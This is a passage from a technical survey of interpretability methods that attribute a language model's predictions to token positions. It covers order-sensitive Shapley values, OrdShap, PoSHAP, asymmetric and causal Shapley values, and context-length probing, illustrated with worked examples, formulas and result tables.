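The scores had correctly identified the two weaker models. The second and third rows also show that the negative tone of "not" wasn't enough to cause the errors, because they mostly disappeared when the phrase was no longer right next to the adjective. BERT's accuracy on negative sentences such as "The movie is bad not gonna lie" also fell, to 91%, which fits less well because its place scores for "not bad" were high.

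### Subject and verb

The last test used pretrained masked language models, which chose between "is" and "are" in sentences with a distracting noun of the opposite number. The distracting noun was either the subject of the relative clause, as in "The surgeons that the chef hates are short", or right before the main verb, as in "The surgeons that hate the chef are short". Place scores were higher here than in the classifiers. The word "that" had an important place but almost no importance as a word, which makes sense because it marks where the clause begins but doesn't indicate number.

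Lu and Datta compared the position scores that the two versions of the method gave to each sentence's subject. They then put a symbol such as "#" in front of each sentence, which moves the subject one position later without changing the grammar.

| Model | Object clause: absolute minus relative | Object clause: loss of accuracy | Subject clause: absolute minus relative | Subject clause: loss of accuracy |
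|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.04 | 5 points | 0.12 | 14 points |
| BERT-Base | −0.03 | 0 | 0.11 | 4 points |
| BERT-Large | −0.05 | 0 | 0.09 | 4 points |
| RoBERTa | −0.04 | 0 | 0.09 | 8 points |

"The surgeons that the chef hates" contains an object clause, and "The surgeons that hate the chef" contains a subject clause. Every model had a larger gap and lost more accuracy on subject clauses. However, the size of the gap does not reliably predict the size of the loss, as the results for BERT-Base and RoBERTa show. The symbol is also a new token that the model has to process, so some of the loss may be unrelated to position.

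Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, avoided that problem by changing only the position numbers, not the text. A sentence that normally occupies positions 1 to 10 might get the numbers 101 to 110. This shift would not affect a model that used only relative order. On a test of grammatical judgement, accuracy fell sharply for every model family they tried except RoBERTa, and the autoregressive ones, GPT-2 and OPT, did worst. GPT-2 gave more than 70% of the sentences their highest probability when they were numbered from the start. OPT models from 125 million to 30 billion parameters also became erratic on other tasks, and larger size didn't help.

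So models outside the BERT family also rely on absolute position. But Sinha and colleagues studied only models with a learned vector for each position. We can't learn anything about rotary encoding from the same test, because rotary encoding depends only on the offsets between tokens.

### Shuffled text as an input

Most shuffled sentences are out of distribution. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, explain why such inputs are a problem even for someone who only wants to describe a particular model. Suppose someone trains a classifier on single words from a sentiment dictionary, then explains its predictions by masking the word. The input is then only the mask token, which never occurred in training. The classifier's output for it, and every score computed from that output, depends on the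 random starting weights and other training settings. People expect a score to reflect what the model learned from data, so they will misread these scores.

Their remedy is to also train the classifier on a copy of each training example that has the same label but most of its tokens removed. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. They did not add shuffled copies, where keeping the label would teach a model that order doesn't matter.

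Lu and Datta deliberately left the data distribution to see how the model itself handles order. They also point out that unnatural text can still have a meaning, since most people would call "film the good very is" positive. Their tests on real sentences partly support them, because the scores predicted errors on text that is odd but readable. The experiment with symbols offers less support than its correlations suggest. A shuffled sequence of arbitrary symbols looks like any other sequence, so the experiment didn't test those networks outside their data distribution.

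O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, separated the effect of losing information from the effect of unfamiliar input. They trained autoregressive networks with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on Wikipedia text in which the first 512 tokens were shuffled and the next 512 were intact. Each network was trained on its own kind of shuffling, so any drop in performance had to come from missing information. The table shows how much of the benefit of the first 512 tokens each kind of shuffling removed.

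| What they shuffled | Loss when predicting the next 256 tokens | Loss when predicting the 256 after that |
|---|---|---|
| All words | 41% | 84% |
| Groups of three words, each kept intact | 31% | 50% |
| Words within each group of three | 14% | 41% |
| Whole sentences | 17% | 14% |

Word order therefore gives such a model information, even far from the word to be predicted, and much of that information is in local order. O'Connor and Andreas then altered the context only at test time, as attribution methods do. Deleting certain kinds of words had done little harm when the model was trained on the altered contexts, but now it did a lot. Shuffling within groups of three had a fairly mild effect with or without that training when predicting the next 256 tokens. On this evidence, the distribution problem is at least as serious for missing words as for local changes of order, so it isn't a specific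 objection to place scores.

As with fine-tuning on texts with gaps, training on shuffled text would produce scores for a different model, and it may not even remove the order. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022) found that masked models trained on shuffled text still contained information about word order, especially if the shuffling came before the text was split into tokens. (O'Connor and Andreas also shuffled words, so the tokens within a word stayed together.)

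A capable model may also undo the shuffling. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) reports that GPT-2 can infer the order of a shuffled context and then predict the next word with little loss of accuracy. A place score might then be low because the model can work out the order from the words alone, much as a second mention of "Tuesday" hides the importance of the first. Larger models still often fail to recover the order. In *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026), recent models recovered scrambled expressions 18.4% of the time when no neighbours stayed together and 40.2% when two adjacent pairs did, counting only expressions that the model could explain well in their normal form.

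### When the places take nearly all the credit

Lu and Datta also analyze the opposite extreme, a model that treats every shuffled text as gibberish and returns the same constant for all of them. The target score stays at that constant until the last place is revealed, so a word gets credit only if it is revealed after all $n$ places, which happens in one of every $n+1$ reveal orders. In a text of 20 words, on average fewer than one word is still missing when the last place is revealed. The target score then jumps from the constant to nearly its final value, and the places share the credit equally.

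Such a result would be useless as an explanation because it would assign almost nothing to the words and couldn't show which places mattered. Lu and Datta describe the word scores as negligible for long texts, but this depends on the model. If the output also required every word, words and places would be equally indispensable, and by symmetry each group would get half the credit.

They argue that no real model is that strict. They expected positions to matter more in grammatical tasks than in sentiment analysis, and this is what they found. Next-token prediction is more like a grammatical task, so a language model's position scores could be high just because shuffled text is hard to continue, whatever its content.

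### Positions as players since 2022

No published work seems to apply Lu and Datta's Order-sensitive Shapley Values to an autoregressive model. The nearest successor is OrdShap, which also moves tokens and gives each one a score for every position it could occupy. Hill and colleagues call it the first method to separate a token's value from its position, and they don't cite Lu and Datta. They tested it on BERT and DistilBERT classifiers. *SyntaxShap* (2024) computes Shapley scores for next-token prediction in autoregressive models, but it scores only words, not their positions.

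In *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models*, Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues (2023) treated positions as players in a different sense. They asked where two masked models find the information for grammatical features such as case and tense. Their nine players are positions relative to a target word, and they removed a position by masking whatever word stood there. Over 247 tasks in 42 languages, the target word got just over half the credit, and the words before it got about 45% more than the words after it. These scores show where useful words tend to stand, but not whether those words would be less useful elsewhere. To test that, Acs and colleagues shuffled the context and retrained the small classifiers that read off the features. Accuracy with multilingual BERT fell from 90.4% to 84.6%.

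*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, by Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), is the closest work on autoregressive models. They slid a ten-word window along a text, so that the same words passed through all ten positions, and used a variant of integrated gradients to compute an average score for each position in GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B. Scrambling the words hardly changed the scores (correlations were above 0.99). The scores therefore describe a general tendency of the model, and by design they can't show that word order mattered in one text and not in another.

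Applying Lu and Datta's method to text generation would also require deciding whether to shuffle the end of the prompt. In their test of subject and verb, the blank stayed in place while other words moved, but an autoregressive model always continues from the last token. If shuffling turns "The film was not good" into a text that ends in "was", the model would continue a different sentence, and the last word's position would get a large score for that reason alone. Keeping the final few tokens fixed would help, but their positions would then have no scores.

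The amount of computation is another obstacle. For each subset, Lu and Datta averaged over 20 altered texts, combining four arrangements with five sets of fillers. At that rate, a single reveal order for a 40-token prompt would take about 1,600 model runs, compared with 40 for ordinary Shapley values with a fixed filler.

Both obstacles are smaller if the players are passages instead of words. A prompt with six retrieved passages would have twelve players and 4,096 subsets, the question could stay at the end, and every arrangement would consist of readable text. There would also be an order effect to measure. *The Order Effect* (2025) found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini performed differently on a paraphrase task when the inputs were swapped, though their order should not matter, and that longer inputs were generally more sensitive to order.

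## How does a token's importance change when it is moved?

In the invented review, "not" has an ordinary Shapley value of −2.5 in "not good" and −1 in "good not". Lu and Datta's method gives one score to a word's actual position. OrdShap, which Hill and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, instead scores each token at every position it could occupy. It is based on games in which a group's worth depends on the order of its members.

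### Games in which order matters

An ordered coalition is a group of players in a particular order. Michalak and Rahwan (2014) introduce the idea in *Implementation of a Value for Generalized Characteristic Function Games* with an example in which several universities invite a foreign expert and share the cost of the trip. The total cost depends on the order in which the expert visits them. In the invented review, the ordered coalition (not, good) is worth −2 and (good, not) is worth +1.

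There are two main ways to extend the Shapley value to such games. Nowak and Radzik (1994), in *The Shapley Value for n-Person Games in Generalized Characteristic Function Form*, always put a new player at the end of the existing order and credit the player with the resulting change. Sánchez and Bergantiños, in *On values for generalized characteristic functions* (1997), insert the new player at every possible place and average the changes. With $\omega$ for the worth of an ordered coalition, $\sigma$ for an ordering of the players in $S$, and $\sigma_{+i,\ell}$ for that ordering with player $i$ inserted at place $\ell$, the second value is

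$$\phi^{\mathrm{SB}}_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \sum_{\sigma} \frac{(n-|S|-1)!}{n!\,(|S|+1)} \sum_{\ell=1}^{|S|+1} \bigl[\omega(\sigma_{+i,\ell}) - \omega(\sigma)\bigr].$$

Nowak and Radzik's formula keeps only the last place, $\ell = |S|+1$, and drops the division by $|S|+1$. The table shows the results of both formulas for the review.

| Change in the target score | not | good |
|---|---|---|
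| Joins first | −1 | +2 |
| Joins second, at the end | −1 | −1 |
| Joins second, average of both places | −2.5 | +0.5 |
| **Nowak-Radzik value** | −1 | +0.5 |
| **Sánchez-Bergantiños value** | −1.75 | +1.25 |

Both pairs of values add up to −0.5, the average worth of the two possible orders.

The two rules share the axiom that fixes this total and the axiom of additivity, but they differ on which players must get zero. Nowak and Radzik require zero for any player who never changes the worth by joining at the end. Suppose "not" had no effect alone or after "good", and only turned a following "good" from +2 to −2. Its Nowak-Radzik value would then be zero, even though it causes the reversal. Sánchez and Bergantiños require zero only for players who change nothing wherever they are inserted, and under their rule "not" would get −1 and "good" +1.

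Sánchez and Bergantiños also need a symmetry axiom, which Nowak and Radzik don't. It gives two players equal values if replacing one with the other never changes the worth of a coalition that contains only one of them. The axiom doesn't consider coalitions that contain both, so two players can count as symmetric even if it matters which of them comes first. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (Szczepański, 2015) describes a payoff that arises only when the players join in one exact order. The Nowak-Radzik value gives all the credit to the last player, while the Sánchez-Bergantiños value splits it equally. If three players earn 6 in one order and nothing in the other five, the total to share is the average, 1. The last player gets all of it under the Nowak-Radzik value and a third under the Sánchez-Bergantiños value.

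The Sánchez-Bergantiños and Nowak-Radzik rules also differ on balanced contributions, a property that requires any two players to gain or lose equally from each other's presence. On its own, "not" is worth −1 and "good" +2. The Sánchez-Bergantiños rule lowers each by 0.75, to −1.75 and +1.25, so the property holds. Nowak and Radzik's rule leaves "not" unchanged and lowers "good" by 1.5, so the property fails.

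### A score for every position

For a text of $n$ tokens, OrdShap gives token $i$ at position $\ell$ the score

$$\gamma_{i,\ell} = \sum_{S \ni i}\ \sum_{\sigma:\, i \text{ at } \ell} \frac{(|S|-1)!\,(n-|S|)!}{(n-1)!\,n!}\,\bigl[\tilde\omega(S,\sigma) - \tilde\omega(S \setminus \{i\},\sigma)\bigr].$$

As before, $\tilde\omega(S,\sigma)$ is the target score when the text is in arrangement $\sigma$ and only the tokens in $S$ are present. The program has to rearrange the whole text before masking, because if it rearranged only the unmasked tokens, a lone unmasked token could never change position.

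The formula averages token $i$'s ordinary Shapley value over the $(n-1)!$ arrangements that place it at position $\ell$. With two words, each position allows only one arrangement, so the matrix contains the ordinary Shapley values of the two reviews.

| Word | In slot 1 | In slot 2 | Average | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | −2.5 | −1 | −1.75 | +1.5 |
| good | +2 | +0.5 | +1.25 | −1.5 |

Hill and colleagues call the average of a row the token's value importance, $\bar\gamma_i$. The position importance is the slope of the straight line that best fits the row:

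$$\beta_i = \frac{\sum_\ell (\ell - \bar\ell)(\gamma_{i,\ell} - \bar\gamma_i)}{\sum_\ell (\ell - \bar\ell)^2},$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the average position. A positive slope means that the token's contribution rises as it moves later in the text.

Hill and colleagues' main theorem is that the value importance equals the Sánchez-Bergantiños value of a related game. In that game, an ordered coalition is worth the average target score over all arrangements of the text that keep the coalition's tokens in the given order, with all other tokens masked. For the two-word review, this is the game in the first table, which is why −1.75 and +1.25 appear again. They also show that the value importance is the ordinary Shapley value for a value function that averages over every arrangement, so it measures what a token contributes to a shuffled text.

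This changes what completeness means, because the two averages add up to −0.5, the mean score over both word orders, while the actual review scores −2. The missing −1.5 is the effect of the actual word order, which the averages don't divide among the words. Lu and Datta's word and place scores, by contrast, add up to −2. With only two words, adding the matrix entries for their actual positions, −2.5 and +0.5, also gives the actual score. This doesn't generally work for longer texts, because each entry then averages over many arrangements of the other tokens.

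### Hats, a bag and gloves

An example from the OrdShap paper shows how far the averages can be from the real score. A person draws items from a pile. A hat is worth 3 if it comes after a bag, and a left and a right glove are together worth 2 if they come after a bag. Everything else is worth nothing. The sequence is hat, hat, hat, bag, right glove, right glove. The hats come before the bag and there is no left glove, so the sequence and all its subsets in the same order are worth 0. All the ordinary Shapley values are therefore zero.

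When a hat comes after the bag, the two items share the 3 equally. If a hat is at position $\ell$, the bag comes before it in $(\ell-1)/5$ of the arrangements, so the hat's score is $0.3(\ell-1)$, which rises from 0 in the first position to 1.5 in the last. The bag's score falls from 4.5 in the first position, where all three hats come after it, to 0 in the last.

| Item | Value importance | Position importance |
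|---|---|---|
| Each hat | 0.75 | +0.3 |
| Bag | 2.25 | −0.9 |
| Each right glove | 0 | 0 |

Given the payoffs, only the bag's position importance is negative. The hats' is positive, although the paper's text mistakenly calls it strongly negative. The slope gives the direction in which a contribution changes, so a positive slope can mean that a negative contribution is getting weaker. For example, "not" in the review has a slope of +1.5 because its contribution goes from −2.5 to −1. In their conference slides, Hill and colleagues say a positive slope means that an item is more important later in the sequence, which is true of the hats but not of "not".

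The value importances of the six items add up to 4.5, and the entries for their actual positions add up to 2.7, although the sequence is worth 0. Unlike ordinary Shapley values, OrdShap shows that the hats and the bag would be valuable in another order, but it doesn't account for the worth of the sequence as it stands.

### Two ways to estimate the scores

An exact calculation needs the target score for every subset in every arrangement, which is about 3.7 billion combinations for 10 tokens. Hill and colleagues propose two approximations. The first estimates the whole matrix by sampling. For each token, it repeats these steps:

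1. Shuffle the text at random and note the token's new position.
2. Draw a random reveal order and unmask all the tokens that precede this one in it.
3. Unmask the token itself, and record the change in the target score under its position.

The estimate of each matrix entry is the average change for that position. The published pseudocode divides by the total number of samples instead of the number for that position, which makes the entries too small by a factor of $n$.

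The second algorithm skips the matrix and fits the averages and slopes directly by weighted least squares:

$$\tilde\omega(S,\sigma) - \tilde\omega(\varnothing) \approx \sum_{i \in S} \bigl[\alpha_i + (\ell_i - \bar\ell)\,\beta_i\bigr],$$

where $\ell_i$ is the position of token $i$ in the arrangement. It first finds the averages $\alpha_i$ with KernelSHAP, a standard regression method for Shapley values, and then fits the slopes $\beta_i$. Each run of the model provides information about all the tokens at once, so this is much faster. On hospital records from one dataset, it took 29 seconds per patient, compared with 41 minutes for the sampling algorithm and 0.7 seconds for KernelSHAP alone.

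Hill and colleagues prove that the regression gives the correct averages, but their proof doesn't cover the slopes, which can be wrong because the regression leaves out the complete text. In the two-word review, order matters only when both words are present, so the fitted slopes are 0 instead of +1.5 and −1.5. With more tokens, the regression includes subsets in which the order effect appears. For the hats and the bag, the fitted slopes would be about +0.30 and −0.91, close to the exact values. Hill and colleagues generally used this algorithm in their experiments because of the computation involved.

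### Hospital records and film reviews

Two of the datasets, MIMIC-III and eICU, contain intensive-care patients' records as sequences of laboratory tests, medications and infusions. For each, Hill and colleagues trained small BERT classifiers to predict whether a patient would die and whether the stay would last three days or more. The MIMIC-III sequences covered the first 12 hours of a stay, with at most 150 tokens. For the third dataset, IMDB film reviews, they used a DistilBERT sentiment classifier. They moved and scored whole sentences in the reviews, so this experiment doesn't test the effect of word order within a sentence.

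The position scores were tested by moving the tokens with the largest scores to the end of the sequence if the score was positive and to the beginning if it was negative. If the scores are right, this should make the model more confident in its original prediction. The table gives the area under the curve of the predicted class's probability as more tokens are moved, averaged over 200 samples per task.

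| Task | OrdShap | Best of five other methods | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, length of stay | 0.885 | 0.783 | 0.761 |
| eICU, mortality | 0.963 | 0.792 | 0.781 |
| MIMIC-III, length of stay | 0.809 | 0.764 | 0.752 |
| MIMIC-III, mortality | 0.808 | 0.783 | 0.783 |
| IMDB, sentiment | 0.883 | 0.874 | 0.870 |

The other methods, which include integrated gradients and KernelSHAP, were not designed to indicate where a token should go, so the random scores are a fairer comparison. OrdShap clearly beats the random scores on eICU and beats them by less on MIMIC-III. On IMDB, the difference is not much larger than the standard errors of 0.008 and 0.009. Hill and colleagues suggest that the classifier can judge a review regardless of the order of its sentences.

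The value scores were tested by keeping or masking the highest-scoring tokens, shuffling the resulting input, and checking whether the prediction stayed the same. OrdShap came first in 9 of 10 comparisons, but eight of those wins were by less than 0.01, which is smaller than the standard errors (0.01 or more). The shuffling also favours OrdShap because its value scores are averages over shuffled inputs.

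In one patient's record, potassium chloride, a treatment for a fairly minor deficiency, had a high value importance for the model's prediction of a short stay but a relatively low KernelSHAP score. OrdShap's slightly negative slope may explain the difference, since it means the medication counts less towards a short stay when it comes late in the record, as it did here.

The clearest evidence comes from synthetic data, where Hill and colleagues knew each token's true value. They made 200 sequences of ten tokens from seven types. At position $i$, token A had a value of $0.1i^2 + 2$ and B had a value of $0.1i^2$. C's value was always 2 and D's was always 0, and the other three types had the negatives of the values of A, B and C. A single score can't distinguish these types reliably, because different types can have similar values at different positions, such as B at position 5 (2.5) and A at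 position 2 (2.4). OrdShap's two scores separated all seven types, both when the model added up the values and when it applied a sigmoid to the sum.

### What a straight line misses

The same data show that summarizing a row by its slope can be misleading. In the model that adds up the values, B's average is 3.85 and its slope is +1.1. The fitted line puts B's contribution in the first position at −1.1, but the true value is +0.1.

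A line can't represent an effect that depends on one particular position. For example, a token that matters only in the middle position has a slope of exactly zero. Real models can have peaks in importance at particular positions. *Optimizing genomic language models for promoter prediction* averaged SHAP scores by position for models that recognize promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins. For models trained to distinguish promoters from shuffled promoters, importance peaked around token 390 in several organisms. The peak was absent when random DNA fragments replaced the shuffled promoters in training, so the models had probably learned a feature of the training data. OrdShap's matrix could reveal such a peak, but the faster algorithm doesn't compute the matrix.

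Language is harder to handle because grammar often depends on neighbouring words. Suppose a 20-token review contains "not" and "good", which have an interaction of −3 only when "good" comes directly after "not". If "not" is fixed in any slot but the last, "good" directly follows it in one in 19 arrangements. The interaction therefore adds only −0.08 to the score of "not" in each of those slots and nothing in the last, so the slope is about 0.001. The slope would be 0.08 if the interaction occurred whenever "good" came anywhere after "not". OrdShap can detect that a word matters more near the beginning or end of a text, but it almost entirely misses an effect that requires two words to be adjacent.

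Even with "not" in its real position, there are about $10^{17}$ ways to arrange the other 19 tokens if they are all different, and nearly all of them are gibberish. The objection to shuffled text as a model input therefore applies to every entry in the matrix, including the entries for tokens' actual positions.

The matrix also takes many model runs to estimate. A 40-token prompt has 1,600 entries, and the sampling algorithm would need 320,000 runs to take 100 samples for each, compared with about 4,000 runs for ordinary Shapley values from 100 reveal orders. Hill and colleagues describe a smaller version with one column for each group of positions, such as the visits in a patient's record. This version still averages over arrangements of the individual tokens, so it doesn't keep the text readable.

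### Averaging over a dataset instead

PoSHAP measures how importance varies with position without rearranging the input. Dickinson and Meyer (2022), in *Positional SHAP (PoSHAP) for Interpretation of machine learning models*, developed it for peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. They compute KernelSHAP scores for every peptide in a test set, then average the scores for each combination of amino acid and position. The resulting table resembles OrdShap's matrix, but it describes a model's behaviour over a whole dataset.

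The peptides had 8 to 10 amino acids, and the shorter ones were padded to 10 with an end marker. The models were LSTMs, an older type of network that processes a sequence step by step. One predicted how strongly peptides bind to immune proteins in rhesus macaques. For one of these proteins, PoSHAP found a preference for serine or threonine in the second position, which agreed with earlier laboratory experiments. Dickinson and Meyer also checked whether an amino acid's score depended on its neighbor. For example, threonine in the second position interacted strongly with leucine in the first. OrdShap's averages and slopes don't identify such pairs.

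The results partly depend on the model. Dickinson and Meyer also trained two types of decision-tree model on another task, predicting a measure of a peptide's size. One gave a table similar to the LSTM's, but the other's table lacked the high scores for histidine and arginine at the start of the peptide. Retraining the LSTMs with different settings hardly changed the tables.

On a dataset containing "not good" and "good not" once each, PoSHAP would produce the same matrix as OrdShap does for the invented review. In ordinary English, though, "good not" is rare and mostly occurs in longer sentences such as "The movie is good not gonna lie". PoSHAP's score for "not" after "good" would reflect those sentences rather than the effect of moving the word in this review. PoSHAP also needs each position to mean the same thing in every sequence. This is roughly true of short peptides that fit into the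 same binding site, but the third word of one sentence has little in common with the third word of another.

Averaging by position makes more sense for prompts that consist of many separate items. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) does this for three autoregressive models, two from Gemma 4 and one from Qwen3. It sums the magnitudes of the gradient-times-input scores within each item, then pools the totals by the item's position. It combines six orderings of the items so that the resulting profile doesn't depend on one arrangement. The paper treats the profiles as descriptive, not causal, because gradients don't show what would happen if an item moved. One could also compute OrdShap's matrix for such prompts, with one row per item, because separate items are readable in any order.

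## Should earlier tokens be credited before later ones?

OrdShap and the method of Lu and Datta move words around to test whether their order matters. Asymmetric Shapley values leave the text unchanged and restrict the order in which tokens are revealed. The ordinary Shapley value averages over every reveal order, including those that reveal the last word before the first. Revealing tokens in text order may seem more natural, because people read from left to right and an autoregressive model can't use a word before it arrives.

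### Dropping the symmetry axiom

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, had a different kind of order in mind. They developed the method for data in which some features cause others. If one feature completely determines another, both carry the same information, and the symmetry axiom makes them share the credit equally. Frye and colleagues argue that one might prefer to give all of it to the cause. They therefore drop the axiom and let the user choose a weight $w(\pi)$ for each reveal order $\pi$:

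$$\phi_i^{(w)} = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(P_i^\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^\pi)\bigr],$$

where $P_i^\pi$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in that order, and the weights add up to 1. Equal weights give the ordinary Shapley value. Completeness, linearity and the null-player axiom hold whatever the weights are.

The distal version allows only orders that reveal every known cause before its effects. A cause then gets credit for everything it indicates about its effects, and an effect gets credit only for what it adds. The proximate version reveals effects first, so a cause gets credit only for what it adds once its effects are known.

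The order in which features are credited can change an explanation a great deal. In a model that predicts income from census data, sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value, but it had the largest score when age, sex, native country and race came before features such as marital status and occupation. To test for discrimination, Frye and colleagues put effects before causes. They made up two college admissions datasets in which men did better than women. In the fair one, the difference came entirely from the departments people applied to. In the unfair one, men also benefited from referrals that the data didn't record. When department came before gender, the score for gender was about zero in the fair dataset and clearly not zero in the unfair one.

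In both examples, the user knew something about the world that justified the reveal order. For text, it's less clear what knowledge would justify one.

### The review from left to right

The simplest way to apply the method to text is to give the left-to-right order a weight of 1 and every other order 0. The table compares this weighting with the opposite order for the invented review. The last two rows show a model that ignores word order and assigns −2 to both arrangements.

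| Text | Reveal order | not | good |
|---|---|---|---|
| not good | left to right | −1 | −1 |
| not good | right to left | −4 | +2 |
| good not | left to right | −1 | +2 |
| good not | right to left | −1 | +2 |
| good not, model that ignores order | left to right | −4 | +2 |
| good not, model that ignores order | right to left | −1 | −1 |

The scores for "not good" differ so much because of the interaction of −3. Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* that asymmetric values give an interaction to whichever feature is revealed last. "Good" gets the −3 when the tokens are revealed left to right, and "not" gets it when they are revealed right to left. Any mixture of the two orders is also a valid asymmetric Shapley value. If the left-to-right order has weight $w$, "not" scores $-4 + 3w$ and "good" scores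 $2 - 3w$, so the score for "good" changes sign at $w = 2/3$.

"Crediting earlier tokens first" is therefore misleading when words reinforce or reverse each other, because the later word gets their joint effect. It's more accurate when words repeat each other. In the note that gives the day of a meeting twice, the first "Tuesday" gets the full 3 and the second gets nothing. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) defends this kind of result for paying people who contribute data. Under the ordinary Shapley value, someone could take half of a colleague's pay by copying their work, and revealing the original first prevents that.

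A more serious problem, shown in the table's last two rows, is that left-to-right scores can depend on word order even when the model ignores it. Such a model gives "not good" and "good not" the same output, but the scores are −1 and −1 for the first text and −4 and +2 for the second. Ordinary Shapley values would be the same for both texts.

### A running total

With a single reveal order, the formula reduces to a difference between neighbouring prefixes:

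$$\phi_t = v(\{1, \dots, t\}) - v(\{1, \dots, t-1\}).$$

A token's score is the change in the target score when a reader reaches that token. The sum of these changes telescopes, so the intermediate values cancel and leave only the last target score minus the first.

Frye and colleagues tested this on a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step. The network was trained to recognize epileptic seizures in one-second recordings of brain activity, each with 178 time steps. The scores fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, while ordinary Shapley values varied by less than a factor of 10 over the whole recording. They then trained separate models on only the beginnings of the recordings, and the accuracy of these models closely matched the running total of the scores.

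The running total correctly showed how much one can predict from the first part of a signal, but it didn't show that the network relied mainly on that part. Seizures usually last 30 to 120 seconds, so each recording was an arbitrary snapshot, and no part of it was systematically more informative than another. The early steps got the credit because they were revealed first. Revealing the signal in reverse would presumably have credited the late steps instead.

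### What comes after the prefix?

For a language model, the prefix of a real text is also a real text, so the method can avoid the gaps and fillers that cause problems for occlusion and ordinary Shapley values. It can also take very little compute, because the causal mask means that one run of the model on the full text gives its next-token probabilities after every prefix. If the target is a single token, that run is enough to score the whole prompt.

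Truncating the prompt causes a problem because it also moves the target to an earlier position. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is" and the target is the log-probability of "Paris". It might be −7 after "The capital of", −8 after "The capital of France" and −0.5 after the full prompt. Crediting each token with the change it produces gives "France" −1 and "is" +7.5. The model may well have encoded the answer by "France" but still give "Paris" a low probability there, because "The capital of France Paris" is ungrammatical.

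Masking the rest of the prompt keeps the target at its original position, but the target then follows a placeholder at every step except the last, so the input is again unlike the training data. When a prompt consists of a document and a question, it is better to keep the question and reveal the document one sentence at a time. Every input is then a shorter, readable document followed by the same question, though the question gets no scores.

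Another option is to fill in the missing tokens with ones that fit the known tokens, as Frye and colleagues' value function does for features. A language model can do this by continuing the prefix. After "The capital of", it might write "Italy is" or "Spain is", which would make "Paris" unlikely. After "The capital of France", it would often write "is", which would make "Paris" likely, so most of the credit would go to "France". The text would stay natural, but the model would have to write many continuations for each prefix.

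The choice of filler also determines whether an early token can get credit for what it indicates about later ones. Van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026, *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*) used asymmetric Shapley values for a model of relapse in 845 patients with colorectal cancer. They put genes before disease stage because genes can affect the outcome through the disease. They agree with Frye and colleagues that a restricted reveal order isn't compatible with fillers that ignore correlations. If the filler for disease stage were the same whatever the genes, revealing the genes first couldn't give them credit for their effect on the disease. Similarly, "once" gets no credit for making "upon a time" predictable when the fillers are masks, but gets nearly all of it when they are continuations.

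### Reading backwards from the target

The closest existing method for autoregressive models uses the opposite order. Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, start with only the token just before the target and lengthen the context backwards, one token at a time. The target always keeps its real neighbours. For every context length $c$, they measure how far the model's prediction is from its prediction with the longest context:

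$$D_c = \sum_{w} p_{\max}(w) \log \frac{p_{\max}(w)}{p_c(w)},$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two predictions are identical. The score of a context token is the amount by which $D_c$ falls when that token joins the context. These scores are asymmetric Shapley values with a single right-to-left reveal order and $-D_c$ as the value function, although Cífka and Liutkus don't present them that way.

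A context that begins mid-sentence is arguably natural for models like GPT-2, even if it may not look it. Developers usually join training documents and cut them into fixed-length pieces, so these models have often seen text that starts at an arbitrary point. A model with different training data might need fine-tuning to handle such contexts.

Cífka and Liutkus scored about 20,000 tokens of English text with two versions of GPT-2 and with GPT-J, using contexts of up to 1,023 tokens. In a passage from a Harry Potter novel, the word "birds" follows "mortally afraid of", and some of the largest changes in its prediction came when the context grew to include an earlier mention of an owl swooping through a window. Most of the improvement in prediction came from the nearest 8 to 256 tokens, but proper nouns kept getting easier to predict as the context grew.

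On average, scores shrank steadily with distance from the target. As with the brain recordings, the reveal order contributes to this pattern, because nearby tokens enter first and get the credit for any information they share with distant ones. Cífka and Liutkus therefore interpret a high score as a sign that a token adds something to the text after it, not that it's important by itself. This helps in finding the distant source of a prediction, because a high score far from the target can't be due to information that the nearer text already contained.

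### Intervening instead of observing

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, argue that one can take causes into account without restricting the reveal order. Their value function is

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr],$$

where $do$ means setting the features in $S$ to their values by intervention instead of merely observing them. The difference matters when two features have a common cause. If the same genes promote both obesity and sleep apnea, observing sleep apnea makes obesity more likely, but causing sleep apnea would not make anyone obese.

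One of their examples is a model that predicts bicycle rentals from the season and the weather. It predicted about 6,100 rentals for a day in October and 6,200 for a day in December, both at about 13 °C. Shapley values that ignored the link between season and temperature explained the two days in much the same way. Asymmetric values gave most of the credit to the season because it affects the temperature. Causal Shapley values gave credit to both the season and the temperature, reflecting that 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December.

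Heskes and colleagues also found that asymmetric values can jump when neither the data nor the model has changed. Their example is a model that outputs 1 if exactly one of two coin flips is heads, and 0 otherwise. The average output is 1/2. When the output is 1, each coin gets 1/4 under the ordinary rule. If someone then declares that the first coin influences the second with a strength of zero, the asymmetric scores change. Knowing only the first coin leaves the expected output at 1/2, so its score drops to 0 and the second coin's rises to 1/2. Causal Shapley values stay at 1/4 each.

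Declaring that "not" comes before "good" has a similar effect on the review, lowering the score for "good" from +0.5 to −1. Still, Heskes and colleagues accept that asymmetric scores may be preferable when the temporal order is clear, because people tend to blame or credit the root cause in a chain of events.

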